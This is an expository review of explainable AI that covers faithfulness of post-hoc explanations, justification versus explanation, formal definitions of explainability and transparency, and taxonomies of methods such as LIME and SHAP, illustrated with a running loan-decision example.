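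An explanation's source is also not quite the same thing as its faithfulness. Sheh and Monteath treat introspective explanations as true, at some level of abstraction. Jacovi and Goldberg are more cautious and regard "inherently interpretable" as a claim to test. Some researchers assumed that attention, the part of a language network that weights some words more than others, showed what the network relied on, but later studies cast doubt on this. An outside analyst, on the other hand, may correctly infer that the refusal depended on missed payments. But as Sheh and Monteath say, the only way to find out where a rationalisation goes wrong is generally to probe the model further.

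### Rudin's argument against post-hoc explanation

Rudin argues that explanations of black boxes "must be wrong". Her reasoning resembles that of Afroogh and colleagues: a lender with a completely faithful surrogate could discard its network. If the surrogate instead agrees with the network on 90% of applicants, a loan officer knows that it misdescribes one refusal in ten, but not whether it misdescribes the refusal at hand. Rudin and colleagues add that when something looks wrong, it can be hard to tell whether the fault lies in the model or in its explanation.

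Agreement on every applicant would not be enough either, because two models can reach the same outputs from different inputs. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary program that American courts use to estimate whether someone will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS's scores, found that race mattered in it, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. But race is correlated with age and criminal history in the data, so a surrogate can use race to imitate a model that never receives it. Rudin argues that ProPublica therefore could not establish from its linear model that COMPAS depends on race, though she does not claim to have shown that COMPAS ignores it.

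The argument works well against a surrogate meant to stand in for the whole model, but it is weaker against more modest claims. An analyst can submit the application again with no missed payments, and if the network approves it, then it is true that the applicant would have got the loan without them. That statement leaves out nearly everything about the network, but this doesn't make it wrong. Freiesleben and König make a similar reply, arguing that explanations have to be simple, so each method describes one aspect of a model and neglects others. They concede that people can rig a model to fool any single method, and recommend using several.

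*In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) goes further and defends explanations that are partly false, comparing them to the idealisations in scientific models. It argues that they can give understanding as long as their users know where they depart from the truth. That condition is demanding, since the loan officer in the 90% example lacks this knowledge. Jacovi and Goldberg agree with Rudin that perfect faithfulness is probably unattainable, but want researchers to measure how faithful a method is for a particular task or group of similar inputs. If a method measured as highly faithful for applicants like the one in the example, that would answer much of Rudin's worry about the applicant's refusal, even if the method failed elsewhere.

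Some defenders appeal to results instead. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2025) cites a study by Senoner and colleagues of radiologists who used an AI system to identify lung lesions. Their accuracy was 4.7 percentage points higher with saliency maps than without them, and they were better at overruling the system when it was wrong. This is good evidence that the maps were useful, but not that they were faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when its answer is right and random punctuation when its answer is wrong. Its users would soon perform better, even though every highlight misrepresented what the model had relied on.

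### Do justifications belong in explainable AI?

Freiesleben and König would keep justifications out of explainable AI. They think the field should make models more transparent so that people can decide whether to trust them, rather than try to persuade people to trust them. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019) recounts that developers of expert systems began adding arguments for a decision when printing the rules behind it proved inadequate. Researchers claimed that this led more people to adopt the systems, but the review warns that justification can turn into persuasion.

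Miller acknowledges that if the aim is to win trust, a convincing account may serve the explainer better than the true cause. The explainer and the explainee then want different things. Sheh and Monteath think that when a service robot's behaviour has surprised someone, an account the user will understand or accept may be better than a true one. That seems harmless enough when the robot has only taken an odd route round a building, but a lender that settled an applicant's complaint this way would be acting against her interests.

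The case for justification is stronger where people have to defend their own decisions. *The human-AI relationship in decision-making* points out that doctors and lawyers must do this whatever technology they use. Hatherley and colleagues argue that clinicians can support a decision with post-hoc explanations and information about a system's design, its reliability and where it tends to fail. Most of that information doesn't explain why the system gave a particular output. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, reserve "justification" for the question of whether it is defensible to use a model at all, for everyone it affects. In this third sense, a lender could justify using its network with evidence of accuracy and fairness, without explaining any individual refusal.

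A person who wants to contest a decision needs both an explanation and a justification. Huang and Grote discuss Kyle Behm, an American job applicant with bipolar disorder, whose rejections led to a lawsuit over the use of personality tests. To build his case, he would first need to know that a better test result would have got him an interview. This claim about the system has to be true. He would also need to challenge the justification for using the test, by arguing that his illness had lowered his result and had little bearing on the job. People can dispute a justification, but they cannot learn from it whether the disputed factor affected their case.

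Contesting a decision also requires knowing more than the main reason for it. Suppose the lender's network had a fourth input, the applicant's sex, and rejected a woman but would have approved an otherwise identical man. Huang and Grote would count this as grounds for a review even if missed payments had influenced the score more than her sex did.

A justification is little help for debugging or audit. An engineer who suspects that the network misreads missed payments learns nothing from the fact that people who miss payments often default. An unfaithful explanation is worse because it can hide the source of an error and lead the developer to correct something else, as Shanklin and colleagues note. Sheh and Monteath therefore require introspective explanations for forensic work and compliance. It seems reasonable to let explainable AI include justifications for the people who need them, as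 long as nobody presents them as explanations.

### The harm a poor explanation can do

Martens, Shmueli and colleagues (2025), in *Beware of "Explanations" of AI*, warn that a poor explanation could do more harm than no explanation. They list seven faults, one of which is unfaithfulness. An explanation may also be irrelevant, unnecessary, incoherent to its reader, or unstable, as when two runs of SHAP on the same refusal pick out different inputs. It may reveal private data or trade secrets, or it may be cherry-picked. In one of their examples, a bank tells a woman that it would have approved her with a higher income, ten more years in her job and a much smaller loan, but withholds the fact that it would have approved her if she were a man. Everything the bank told her is true of the model, so a faithfulness test of that statement alone would not catch the deception.

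The harms they describe include people making bad decisions because they trust a flawed output whose explanation sounds right, and a credit officer ignoring a good model because its explanations are baffling. Their examples are hypothetical, so they show how such harm could occur but not how often it does. The first harm has some experimental support. Hatherley and colleagues cite a study by Eiband and colleagues in which explanations with no real content produced about as much self-reported trust as genuine ones.

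Even a faithful explanation can mislead someone who takes it as an answer to a different question. Martens and colleagues distinguish "why did the system deny me credit" from "why am I not credit-worthy". A model may predict default well from inputs that correlate with its causes but don't cause it themselves. If years in the job is such an input, staying another year would get the applicant her loan without making her more likely to repay it.

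## Can the terms be given one precise definition?

Some researchers have tried to settle these disputes by defining the terms with formulas. A formula has to specify what goes into an explanation, which makes gaps and contradictions easier to find. The two best-developed attempts clarify what an explanation needs, but neither gives a quantity that anyone could calculate, and their definitions of transparency conflict.

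### A formula for the model's logic

Rosenfeld and Richardson (2019), in *Explainability in Human-Agent Systems*, define the terms for software agents that learn from data and work with people. F is the set of features, and R is the set of records, one for each past case. R × F pairs every record with every feature, so it amounts to the whole table of training data. T is the set of targets, the known answers that the agent should learn to predict. L is the learning algorithm's result, the model fitted to all this. I, the interpretation, is a function that takes the model and the data and returns a representation of the model's logic. E, the explanation, is then

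E = I(L(R × F, T))

Suppose the lender had fitted its loan rule to past loans instead of writing it by hand, and had arrived at the same weights. F would contain income, missed payments and years in the job. Each record in R would hold one past borrower's three values, and T would show who repaid. L would be the rule, which I could print. If L were the neural network, I might explain it with a SHAP chart or a small surrogate tree. A global explanation draws on all the records and targets, while a local one uses a single record r and its target t.

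The other terms describe how I relates to L and to the user. Faithfulness is the degree to which the logic in I resembles the logic of L. Explicitness is how easily the intended user understands what I returns. A transparent explanation must be easy for the user to understand, and its logic must be the same as the model's, which Rosenfeld and Richardson write as I ≃ L. The printed rule is transparent to anyone who can do the arithmetic. The SHAP chart's logic is not the network's, so the network is interpretable but not transparent. A printout of every setting in the network would be completely faithful but not transparent, because nobody could understand it.

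The notation also shows why a justification needs no link to the model's logic. An analyst can check the lender's statement that people with two missed payments default more often than other borrowers using only one column of the data table and the repayments in T. The calculation doesn't use L, so the statement would be just as true if the lender had refused her by lottery. Rosenfeld and Richardson therefore assume no connection between I and L for a justification, and they note that even a system nobody can interpret can provide one.

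The formula has no term for the user, though. Rosenfeld and Richardson say that explainability is the understanding a user achieves, and that two users may get different explanations from the same interpretation. In the formula, E is whatever I returns, so it is the same for the applicant as for an engineer. The formula also has a smaller problem with local explanations, because R contains only training records and T contains only known answers. The refused applicant is not in the training data, and nobody knows whether she would have repaid. The definition needs a symbol for a new case and another for the model's prediction, both of which would be easy to add.

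The condition I ≃ L would be harder to repair, because Rosenfeld and Richardson do not say how to measure whether two pieces of logic are the same. If the lender doubled every weight in its rule and raised the pass mark from 6 to 12, it would make the same decisions. It would also make the same decisions if it replaced the rule with a list giving the decision for every possible applicant. Most people would say that the logic stayed the same in the first case and changed in the second, but the formula does not settle either case.

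### A formula that includes the explainee

Sokol and Flach make the explainee's knowledge part of the definition. *Defining Explainability*, a set of teaching slides that presents the same idea, writes it as

Explainability = Reasoning(Transparency | Background Knowledge)

and labels the right-hand side "understanding". The vertical bar means "given", as it does in probability theory, although the formula involves no probabilities. Transparency is insight, of any complexity, into how a system operates. Background knowledge is information from outside the system, such as the audience's expertise and the setting in which people use the system. Reasoning is the processing of information by a person or an algorithm.

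Transparency is much easier to achieve here than in Rosenfeld and Richardson's account. The printout of the network's settings counts as transparency because it gives insight into the network, however complex. But the printout does not make the network explainable to the applicant, since she cannot reason from it.

The loan rule is transparent, but the applicant still needs some background knowledge to reason about it. For linear models, Sokol and Flach list the meaning of the weights, the effect of correlated features and the need to put features on comparable scales. Scale matters even for the loan rule, where income has a weight of 2 only because the lender counts it in units of 10,000. If the lender counted single units of currency, the weight would be 0.0002, and a reader who did not know about scales might conclude that income hardly mattered.

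Sokol and Flach use decision trees to show how a model can be transparent without being explainable. Suppose the lender converts its rule into a tree that tests missed payments first, then years in the job, and finally income. The applicant's path follows the branches for two missed payments and three years in the job. Because she earns less than 45,000, it ends at a leaf, or end point, marked "refuse". If the tree were shallow and had few branches, she could trace this path in a drawing, provided she knew how to read one and understood the features.

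But a tree with these questions in this order, covering up to five missed payments and twenty years in the job, needs 81 separate questions about income, because the required income differs with each additional year. The remaining combinations lead to approval at any income. This tree makes the same decisions as the one-line rule and is just as open to inspection. The applicant could still trace her own path, but she would struggle to see the whole policy, including that every missed payment counts equally. Sokol and Flach would have an algorithm do this reasoning. It could find the neighbouring leaf marked "approve" and report the income she needed.

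If the system represents things in a way that does not fit the explainee's knowledge, the explainer may have to translate first, for example by replacing pixels with recognisable parts of an image. Sokol and Flach also sort the field's many near-synonyms into properties, roles and actions, which shows that some of these words cannot share a definition. In the loan case, transparency is a property the rule can have before anyone asks about it. A statement about default rates plays the role of justification when someone uses it to defend the refusal. Explaining is an action, so it needs someone to do it and someone to receive it.

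The formula does not specify how much understanding is enough. Sokol and Flach use Kulesza and colleagues' distinction between functional understanding, such as knowing that a switch turns on a light, and structural understanding, such as knowing how the circuit works. An applicant who knows only that another year in her job would get her the loan has functional understanding of the rule. Whether that makes the rule explainable to her depends on what she needs. Sokol and Flach want researchers to test the understanding people gain, and suggest that the explainer could question the explainee. For instance, the lender might ask the applicant whether an extra 3,000 of income would have been enough. Such a test could show that an explanation had failed, but only for the people tested. Even under one precise definition, the same model can therefore count as explainable to some audiences but not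 others.

### How often researchers define their goals

Most papers on explainability contain no formal definition of it. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues, including Rudin, used a language model to survey the field for *Position* (2026), a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML. They searched abstracts from ICML and two other leading conferences, NeurIPS and ICLR, for words such as "interpretable" and "explainability", and had the model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, discard papers that were not mainly about the subject. The model then answered twenty yes-or-no questions about what the remaining 617 papers claimed. Most of these papers dated from 2023 and 2024, although the detailed results also include ICLR 2025.

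The model classified a new method as the main contribution of 77% of the papers. Only 11% claimed to define interpretability or explainability formally, and 11% claimed to include a user study. Tests of faithfulness were far more common, at 56%. About a fifth of the papers were mainly theoretical, but Moshkovitz and colleagues found that the theory usually dealt with side issues.

To check the model's accuracy, they answered 25 randomly chosen questions about individual papers themselves, and agreed with the model on 22 (88%). This is a small check, since the 25 answers were spread over twenty different questions. Errors at that rate would not change the finding that most papers propose methods, but they could distort the counts of rare features. If the model wrongly answered "yes" for 12% of papers without a definition, it would report definitions in 12% of papers even if there were none.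 That does not seem to have happened, since the same procedure found no formal definitions in 2025 papers from the computer-vision conference CVPR, and found them in about 4% of papers from ACL, a language-processing conference.

The wording of the question may be a bigger problem. It asked for a "formal mathematical definition", so the model should have answered "no" for a paper that defined its goal precisely in words. Yet Moshkovitz and colleagues say that a definition need not be purely mathematical, as long as it specifies what is being explained and to whom. By that standard, the 11% may be too low. The sample is also broader than their criticism, which concerns post-hoc methods. Half the papers were mainly about models that are interpretable by design, and only a quarter were mainly about post-hoc explanation. They relied on each paper's stated topic because, without an agreed definition,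 they saw no other way to decide which papers belonged to the field.

Moshkovitz and colleagues also surveyed people who use the methods. They excluded nine of the 43 respondents because they used only interpretable models, leaving 34 researchers and practitioners, about 70% of them academics. The 34 reported using 40 different methods. The 24 who used feature attribution named 16 methods between them. When asked about difficulties, 44% said they did not know how to check the quality of an explanation, and 26% did not know how to set a method's parameters. Ease of use or good documentation influenced the choice of method for 53%, while 29% cited rigorous research behind the method.

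Even so, 44% said the methods had helped significantly, and another 32% moderately. People evidently find explanations useful without a shared definition. Moshkovitz and colleagues add that satisfied users may have been more willing to respond, and that earlier research found practitioners enthusiastic about explanations they had misunderstood. A survey of opinions therefore cannot show whether the methods really helped.

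They discuss three objections to putting definitions first. One is that many existing methods are so flawed that researchers should look for better ones rather than build theory around them. They reply that they want clear goals and tests for future methods, not theorems about old ones. Another objection is that new methods can help practitioners now, while theory may take years. They reply that sound principles will bring larger gains in the long run. That is a prediction, and their own respondents reported benefits, which gives the objection some support.

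Their reply is stronger against the remaining objection, which is that definitions may emerge from practice, as theory followed successful methods in deep learning. Deep-learning researchers could tell that a new method was better because it predicted more accurately on shared tests. Researchers in explainable AI have no comparable measure, so they could develop methods for years without knowing which ones were improvements.

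### One definition or several

The main argument for a shared definition is that it lets researchers compare results and prove claims wrong. Moshkovitz and colleagues give counterfactual explanations as a good example, because they have the clear goal of finding the smallest change that would alter a decision. Suppose a program reports that a rejected loan applicant needed 5,000 more in income. If an analyst resubmits her application with 4,000 more and the lender approves it, the program was wrong. If two programs report different amounts and either amount would get the loan approved, the program that reported the smaller one did better.

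Feature attribution lacks an agreed goal of this kind. When two correct SHAP calculations give different answers about whether the applicant's income counted against her, nobody can say which is better until someone specifies what the numbers are for. A shared definition would help here, but it would only need to cover this one type of explanation. Moshkovitz and colleagues call a formal definition of explanation in general the "holy grail", and in their checklist for authors they ask only that each paper define its own goal with its users in mind.

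Philosophers have long disagreed about how to define explanation in general. Buijsman (2023), in *Why and How Should We Explain AI?*, sets out three accounts that explainable AI might use. According to the philosopher James Woodward, an explanation shows how an outcome would change if someone intervened on its cause. It must include the cause's actual value and a general statement, at least approximately true, of how the outcome changes with the cause. That statement must give the actual outcome for the actual value and correctly give a different outcome for at least one other value. The loan rule meets these conditions. With the applicant's income and years in the job held fixed, it gives a score of 5 for two missed payments and 8 for one, so her missed payments explain the refusal. Buijsman notes that a counterfactual explanation usually offers one alternative case without the general statement.

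Philip Kitcher, another philosopher, thinks that explanations work by unifying. Newton's laws explained so much because the same pattern of reasoning applied to falling objects and to planets. The loan rule is such a pattern, since anyone can use it to derive the decision from an applicant's three values. Mechanists explain a thing by describing its parts and how they work together. An explanation can satisfy some of these accounts and not others. If a surrogate tree reproduced all of the network's decisions, it might satisfy Kitcher, and it would correctly predict the effect of changing an application. But a mechanist would learn nothing from it about how the network's parts produce those decisions.

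Other accounts emphasise the person who asks. Rosenfeld and Richardson summarise Peter Achinstein's view that explaining is an act of communication that gives someone the knowledge they requested. In their example, a network scores how similar two pictures are, and showing the user the pictures may be enough of an explanation. But the pictures reveal nothing about the network's logic, so they would not count as an interpretation in Rosenfeld and Richardson's own formula. They are more like a justification, because the user can see that the score is reasonable.

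People also want different things explained. *From Explanations to Interpretability and Back* (Räz, 2024) proposes distinguishing kinds of interpretability by which part of machine learning is to be explained and which part explains it. For instance, the weights of the loan rule can explain the refusal, and past loans can explain the weights. Räz also denies that every explanation answers a question of the form "why this rather than that?" When a question does draw a contrast, it may be between models or datasets. The applicant might ask why the network refused her when an earlier model had approved her, and a list of changes to her application would not answer that.

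Beisbart and Räz accept that there may be no unified picture of interpretability. They treat "interpretability" and "explainability" as synonyms and define both in terms of understanding, which can involve several kinds of question. They criticise the sharper distinction drawn by Erasmus and colleagues, who argue that philosophers' existing accounts of explanation already allow people to explain a neural network's output, for example by tracing it as a chain of causes. On this view, the explanation is very hard to understand, and "interpretation" means relating it to an easier one. Beisbart and Räz find this distinction arbitrary, since explainability researchers plainly do not think they already have an explanation. They think the problems matter more than the words, and some relevant research, such as work on why deep networks generalise so well, uses neither word.

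Krishnan (2020), in *Against Interpretability*, doubts that a formal definition could succeed. To judge whether a definition of interpretability is correct, researchers need an adequate idea of interpretability to compare it with, and she thinks they don't have one for algorithms. If someone defined an interpretable model as one with fewer than ten inputs, critics could reject the definition but could not show that it was mistaken. This is a good argument against anyone who claims to have found what the word really means, but it is less effective against researchers who agree to use a word in a certain way so that they can compare results.

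Krishnan also argues that interpretability is usually a means to another end, such as preventing discrimination, and that people should state the problem in terms of that end. A lender worried about discrimination could examine its past loans for bias and compare approval rates for men and women with similar finances, without interpreting the network. Researchers who treat the lack of interpretability as the problem may overlook such solutions. Krishnan does not say that they should give up the concept. In *Against Interpretability*, a summary of her paper, Pedeferri (2021) quotes her as saying that it "does not make a decisive case" for doing so.

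Buijsman agrees with much of what Krishnan says about discrimination, though he notes that measures of fairness may not catch every problem. He is less convinced by her view that when a person and a machine disagree, it is often sufficient to know which inputs each used. Suppose a loan officer would approve the applicant and the network would refuse her, and both relied on her missed payments. The lender still wouldn't know which of them had used that information better. Buijsman says that when people disagree like this, they ask each other for reasons.

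Beisbart and Räz call Krishnan's conclusion "too quick". They say interpretability may be valuable in itself, or it may be useful for many purposes, as money is. The comparison is a reasonable defence of the general concept, but it doesn't help with measurement, because interpretability, unlike money, has no units. To measure interpretability, researchers need to know its purpose. It is probably best to keep the general words fairly loose and define precisely what a particular explanation should do for a particular group of people.

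### Vocabularies for a single field

Two groups published vocabularies of this narrower kind in 2026. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* defines seven terms for software that analyses tissue images, and gives each term its own question and kind of evidence.

| Term | Question | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | Can a pathologist understand the model's structure or output without an added explanation? | Inspection of a simple model, or of an output such as a count of dividing cells |
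| Explainability | Does faithful and suitable evidence accompany the output? | Tests of faithfulness, and of stability across scanners and stains |
| Transparency | Is there enough public information to scrutinise and govern the system? | A checklist of disclosures |
| Causal validity | Does the highlighted region affect the prediction? | A new prediction with the region covered |
| Causability | Does the explanation give a pathologist a clinically useful understanding? | Agreement with experts and clinical criteria |
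| Justifiability | Is there a reasonable defence for using the model? | Studies of accuracy, fairness and clinical value |
| Contestability | Can pathologists and patients challenge an output? | Working procedures for review and appeal |

The distinction between causal validity and causability is especially useful for telling a faulty explanation from a faulty model. Suppose a heatmap highlights the edge of a slide, and covering that edge changes the model's prediction. The heatmap has causal validity because it correctly shows what influenced the model, but it has low causability because the edge has no medical meaning. A pathologist who saw only that the heatmap looked wrong might blame the heatmap when the fault was in the model.

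The vocabulary is meant to help researchers compare studies and regulators know what a claim means, but its definitions do not always suit other fields. Under them, a complex network is interpretable if a pathologist can recognise and check its output, such as an outline around each cell nucleus. This makes sense when the pathologist can look at the same tissue, but a lender cannot check a prediction of default by looking at the applicant. Rudin would not call the network interpretable in either case.

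*In Terms of Explainability* (Leue, Bairy and Schwammberger, 2026) proposes definitions for systems that explain themselves, mainly to support future technical standards. It defines an explanation as information that helps a person understand an explanandum (the thing being explained) in a certain context and for a certain goal. The person represents a target group, such as a machine's owners or its maintenance workers. An explainable system has some means of producing such explanations, either of itself or of another system. It is self-explainable only if it explains itself.

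Their example is a coffee machine connected to a smart home. Bob orders a coffee several times, gets nothing and gives up. Later, the smart-home app tells him that the order failed because the machine was still being cleaned. If the app and the machine are separate systems, the machine is not self-explainable, though it would be if it displayed the message itself. By the same reasoning, a network whose decisions an analyst explains with SHAP is not self-explainable.

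The example also shows that a word can mean different things in different fields. Leue and colleagues call the app's message post-hoc because it came after the event, and they would call a warning before the event ante-hoc. In machine learning, these words usually describe how an explanation relates to the model. If the lender showed the applicant its written rule after refusing her, the explanation would be ante-hoc in the machine-learning sense and post-hoc in Leue and colleagues' sense.

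Leue and colleagues later add to their definition that the information must be provably correct and must measurably improve understanding. They think correctness is achievable because engineers build these systems from models and can derive explanations from those models, though they admit that models of a system's surroundings can never be completely correct. The lender could meet the first condition with its written rule. A surrogate tree that agreed with the network on 90% of applicants would not count as even a poor explanation of the network. Requiring provable correctness may be sensible for certifying a machine, but it is awkward for research, because anyone measuring how often explanations are wrong needs a definition that allows an explanation to be wrong.

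## How are taxonomies of explanation methods built?

Researchers can classify explanation methods without agreeing on what an explanation is. A taxonomy sorts methods into categories by their properties. A lender with an opaque neural network might use one to find methods that would work on it, and a researcher might use one to look for combinations of properties nobody has tried. Speith (2022), in *A Review of Taxonomies of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Methods*, lists six papers from 2021 alone that contain a taxonomy.

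### The steps

The builder of a taxonomy has to decide what to classify. In *Classification of Explainable Artificial Intelligence Methods through Their Output Formats*, Vilone and Longo (2021) classify only methods designed to produce explanations. They exclude tools for visualising data or selecting features, although these can also help people understand a model. They also exclude papers that only apply an existing method to a new problem, partly to keep the number of papers manageable. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues classify both models and methods, so the written loan rule would go under linear models and SHAP under methods that work on any model. Schwalbe and Finzel's *A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* mainly classifies the traits that other surveys use to distinguish methods.

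The next step is to collect papers. Vilone and Longo searched Google Scholar for three phrases, one of them "interpretable machine learning". They got several thousand results, but only the first ten pages contained relevant articles, which gave them about 170 peer-reviewed publications. They found 50 more in the reference lists of those articles, and kept following references until they found nothing new. Following references can uncover papers that use unusual terms, but it is likely to miss very recent papers, which few people have cited yet.

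The builder then chooses which properties to sort the methods by. These should suit the taxonomy's purpose. Sorting methods by year of publication, for example, would not help a lender choose one. The builder must also decide whether categories may overlap. In a strict tree, every method has exactly one place, which works only if no method fits two categories at the same fork. "Local" and "visual" cannot share a fork, because a saliency map is both. One solution is to record each property separately, so that a method can be local in scope and visual in form.

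Even the division between readable models and post-hoc methods can blur. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues count linear regression as transparent, but say it may need post-hoc methods, mainly visualisation, for a non-expert audience.

Finally, the builder can test the scheme on well-known methods. If a method fits nowhere, a category is missing, and if it fits in two places, the categories may overlap unintentionally. Schwalbe and Finzel tried their scheme on more than 50 methods, chosen for variety and recency. This shows that the scheme can describe very different methods, but not how often it would fail on methods picked at random.

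### Four ways to divide the methods

Speith compared eleven papers published between 2019 and 2021 and found four approaches to choosing the properties by which a taxonomy divides methods. Five papers take what he calls the conceptual approach and four take a mixed approach. The other two fit neither group, so he assigned each to its own approach, one based on how methods function and the other on their results. His review is good evidence that people build taxonomies in these ways, but not of how common each way is, because he picked papers he considered representative instead of searching systematically.

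The functioning-based approach sorts methods by how they extract information from a model. Speith illustrates it with three categories from a 2019 survey by Samek and Müller. Methods that use local perturbations change the inputs slightly and record how the output changes. Methods that leverage structure use something particular to the model, such as the gradients of a neural network. Meta-explanations combine explanations that other methods have produced. For example, SpRAy, which Schwalbe and Finzel describe, groups the heatmaps for many images to find patterns in a model's behaviour. A lender could similarly group the attributions for a thousand refusals and might find a set of applicants whom the network refused mainly because they had been in their jobs for only a short time.

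Speith adds two categories from Barredo Arrieta and colleagues: architecture modification, which changes a complex model's design to simplify it, and the extraction of examples. He recommends the functioning-based approach to people who want to develop new methods, because it shows them the principles that existing methods use.

The result-based approach sorts methods by what they produce. A 2021 paper by McDermid and colleagues has three categories: feature importance, surrogate models and examples. Methods that function differently can produce the same kind of result. An analyst might build a surrogate of the lender's network by submitting altered applications or by using the network's internal structure, and both methods would go in the surrogate category.

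Speith thinks this approach suits people choosing a method for an application, because they usually know what kind of explanation their users need. He adds that laypeople can often understand feature importance and examples quickly, whereas surrogate models are for people with a solid background in machine learning. That seems too general, because a loan applicant might find a surrogate decision tree with three questions easier to use than a chart of feature importance.

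The conceptual approach describes each method along several dimensions. The core ones are whether the method is ante-hoc or post-hoc, model-agnostic or model-specific, and local or global. Speith applies the model-agnostic distinction only to post-hoc methods, which gives three types: ante-hoc, post-hoc model-agnostic, and post-hoc model-specific. Each type can be local or global, which makes six combinations. Vilone and Longo add the output format (numeric, rule-based, textual, visual or mixed), which raises the number to thirty.

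Their survey has a chapter for each format, divided by the kinds of model the methods work on. The chapter on textual explanations has sections on methods for particular kinds of model but none on model-agnostic methods. Combining dimensions makes gaps like this easy to see. Speith recommends the conceptual approach to people who want a solid overview of the field, including those working across disciplines. He notes that people building a taxonomy can add dimensions to suit their purpose, but warns that the core dimensions are technical and may not interest a psychologist, who might want to know which explanations people find easy to understand.

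The mixed approach combines elements of the others. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues first separate transparent models from post-hoc methods, then divide the post-hoc methods into those that work on any model and those for a particular kind of model. Below that they distinguish six kinds of explanation: text, visualisation, local explanation, example, simplification and feature relevance. They also record the specific technique and the type of data its creators tried it on. They arrange about 400 contributions this way and add a second taxonomy for deep learning.

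They sorted many papers and found that, among methods for any model, about as many publications covered feature relevance as simplification. Visual methods were less common, which they attribute to the difficulty of drawing a useful picture of a model from its inputs and outputs alone.

Speith recommends the mixed approach to newcomers because it brings together the most important distinctions, and because papers that use it present many methods. But he also advises caution, since these taxonomies list overlapping categories as if they were alternatives. Newcomers are probably the readers least able to notice the overlap.

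### Classifying LIME

LIME is a good test of the four approaches because it is well known and hard to classify. Suppose again that the lender's network has learned the written rule exactly, and that an analyst runs a basic version of LIME on the refused application. LIME fits its weighted sum to the network's scores for altered copies of the application, such as one with an income of 43,000 and another with only one missed payment.

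Because the network's scores follow a weighted sum, the fit is exact. LIME returns the rule's weights: 2 for income, −3 for missed payments and 1 for years in the job. With a more complicated network, the weights would be approximate and hold only for applicants similar to this one.

| Approach | Where LIME goes | What this tells the lender | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functioning | Local perturbations | The weights come from altered applications, so they may depend on which alterations the analyst makes | Whether the result is a list of numbers, a small model or a set of examples |
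| Result | Feature importance | The applicant can see a number for each input | The numbers also form a small model that can predict her score |
| Conceptual | Post-hoc, model-agnostic and local, with mixed output | LIME would still work if the lender replaced its network, but it explains one refusal at a time | How LIME obtains the weights and what they measure |
| Mixed | Post-hoc and model-agnostic, under both simplification and local explanation | A simple model can stand in for the network near this applicant | The weights also show the influence of each input |

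Speith illustrates the functioning-based approach with a survey by Samek and Müller, which he says puts LIME in a further category, "explaining with surrogates". He leaves this category out of the approach because a surrogate is something a method produces, not a way of extracting information. The survey therefore does not classify LIME by how it functions.

The result-based entry doesn't show an important difference between LIME and SHAP. McDermid and colleagues put both under feature importance and describe them as perturbation-based. But for this refusal, SHAP gives income a value of −2 when the comparison group is all applicants, because it compares her income with the average. LIME gives income a weight of +2, because it measures how much her score would rise if she earned another 10,000. Both methods give −3 for missed payments only because she has missed exactly one more payment than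 the average applicant. A lender that used the two methods interchangeably could tell her that her income had counted against her, or that income counts in an applicant's favour, without realising that these statements describe different things.

How the lender uses LIME's output also depends on whether they treat it as feature importance or as a surrogate model. A lender looking for the most important input would stop at missed payments, while one using the weights as a small model could enter a higher income and see whether it was enough for approval.

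The three core labels of the conceptual approach fit SHAP as well as LIME, and would also fit a counterfactual explanation that an analyst found by submitting altered applications. Output format separates LIME from SHAP, since Vilone and Longo class LIME's output as mixed and SHAP's as numerical, but for this loan both methods would return three numbers.

The mixed approach records that LIME builds a simple, local model. The word "local" is needed because "simplification" alone could suggest a replacement for the whole network. Speith argues that LIME could plausibly fit all four categories usually found at the lowest level of mixed taxonomies: simplification, feature relevance, visual explanation and local explanation. The lender cannot learn from any of the four approaches, as applied here, how closely LIME's weights match the network.

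### A survey of surveys

Schwalbe and Finzel include such measures of quality in their taxonomy. They wanted it to cover every relevant trait in the existing literature, so they started from surveys instead of individual methods.

They searched Google Scholar for combinations of terms about machine learning, explanation and taxonomies. For each search, they scanned the titles of the first 300 results, then read the abstracts of the promising ones, and later followed references to further reviews. They also searched for general surveys of explainable AI, because a survey may use a taxonomy without mentioning it in the title. Reviewers of their paper suggested some additions.

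This gave them more than 70 surveys published between 2010 and early 2021, most from 2019 onwards. They describe more than 50 in detail. To choose these, they considered each survey's focus, length, level of detail, audience, date and citations per year, and left out some that were very narrow or seldom cited. Selecting partly by citations probably favours widely used vocabulary over unusual but useful distinctions.

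Schwalbe and Finzel then merged terms that meant the same thing. For example, some authors call model-agnostic methods "pedagogical" or "black-box", and call model-specific methods "decompositional" or "white-box". Schwalbe and Finzel also found a category between the two, for methods that need some of a model's intermediate outputs but not its full design. One of these, DeepRED, extracts rules from a neural network by working backwards through its layers.

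Their taxonomy has three main parts, in the order in which someone might build a system that gives explanations:

- **The problem** covers the task, the type of data and how interpretable the model already is.
- **The explanator** is the component that produces the explanation. Its traits include the inputs it needs, the output it gives, whether users can interact with it, and formal constraints such as a limit on the number of times it may query the model.
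- **The metrics** measure how good the explanation is. Some need no human judgement, some need people to do a simplified task, and others need people to use the finished system for its real purpose.

The lender's problem is to explain approvals and refusals by an opaque network that receives three numbers. The lender might require an explanator that explains one decision at a time and doesn't need the network's settings. It could then test LIME without human judgement by comparing LIME's predictions with the network's scores for new altered applications. It could ask volunteers to read LIME's weights and predict what the network would decide about an invented applicant. Or it could measure whether loan officers who had the weights caught more of the network's mistakes in their daily work.

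Schwalbe and Finzel classify LIME as a post-hoc, model-agnostic and local method that explains how a model processes its inputs. They list its type as feature importance and contrastive explanation, and its form as visual, though "visual" fits a heatmap over an image better than three loan weights. They also call LIME a "corner case" because its linear model may itself serve as an explanation. The added detail thus describes LIME more fully, but LIME remains hard to place. Its entry includes no scores on their metrics, so it would help the lender decide what to measure but not what results to expect.

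They say the taxonomy covers all the relevant aspects they found in the literature. They accept that their search terms and current research interests biased that literature, and that no survey of such a fast-growing field will stay complete.

### Fact sheets instead of a tree

In *Explainability Fact Sheets*, Sokol and Flach (2019) propose a detailed description of each method rather than a short tree. Every method would come with a document, like the nutrition label on packaged food, that describes it under 36 headings in five groups. They gathered the headings from papers that introduce methods and papers that propose criteria for judging them. They say their only change was to group similar ideas that had different names.

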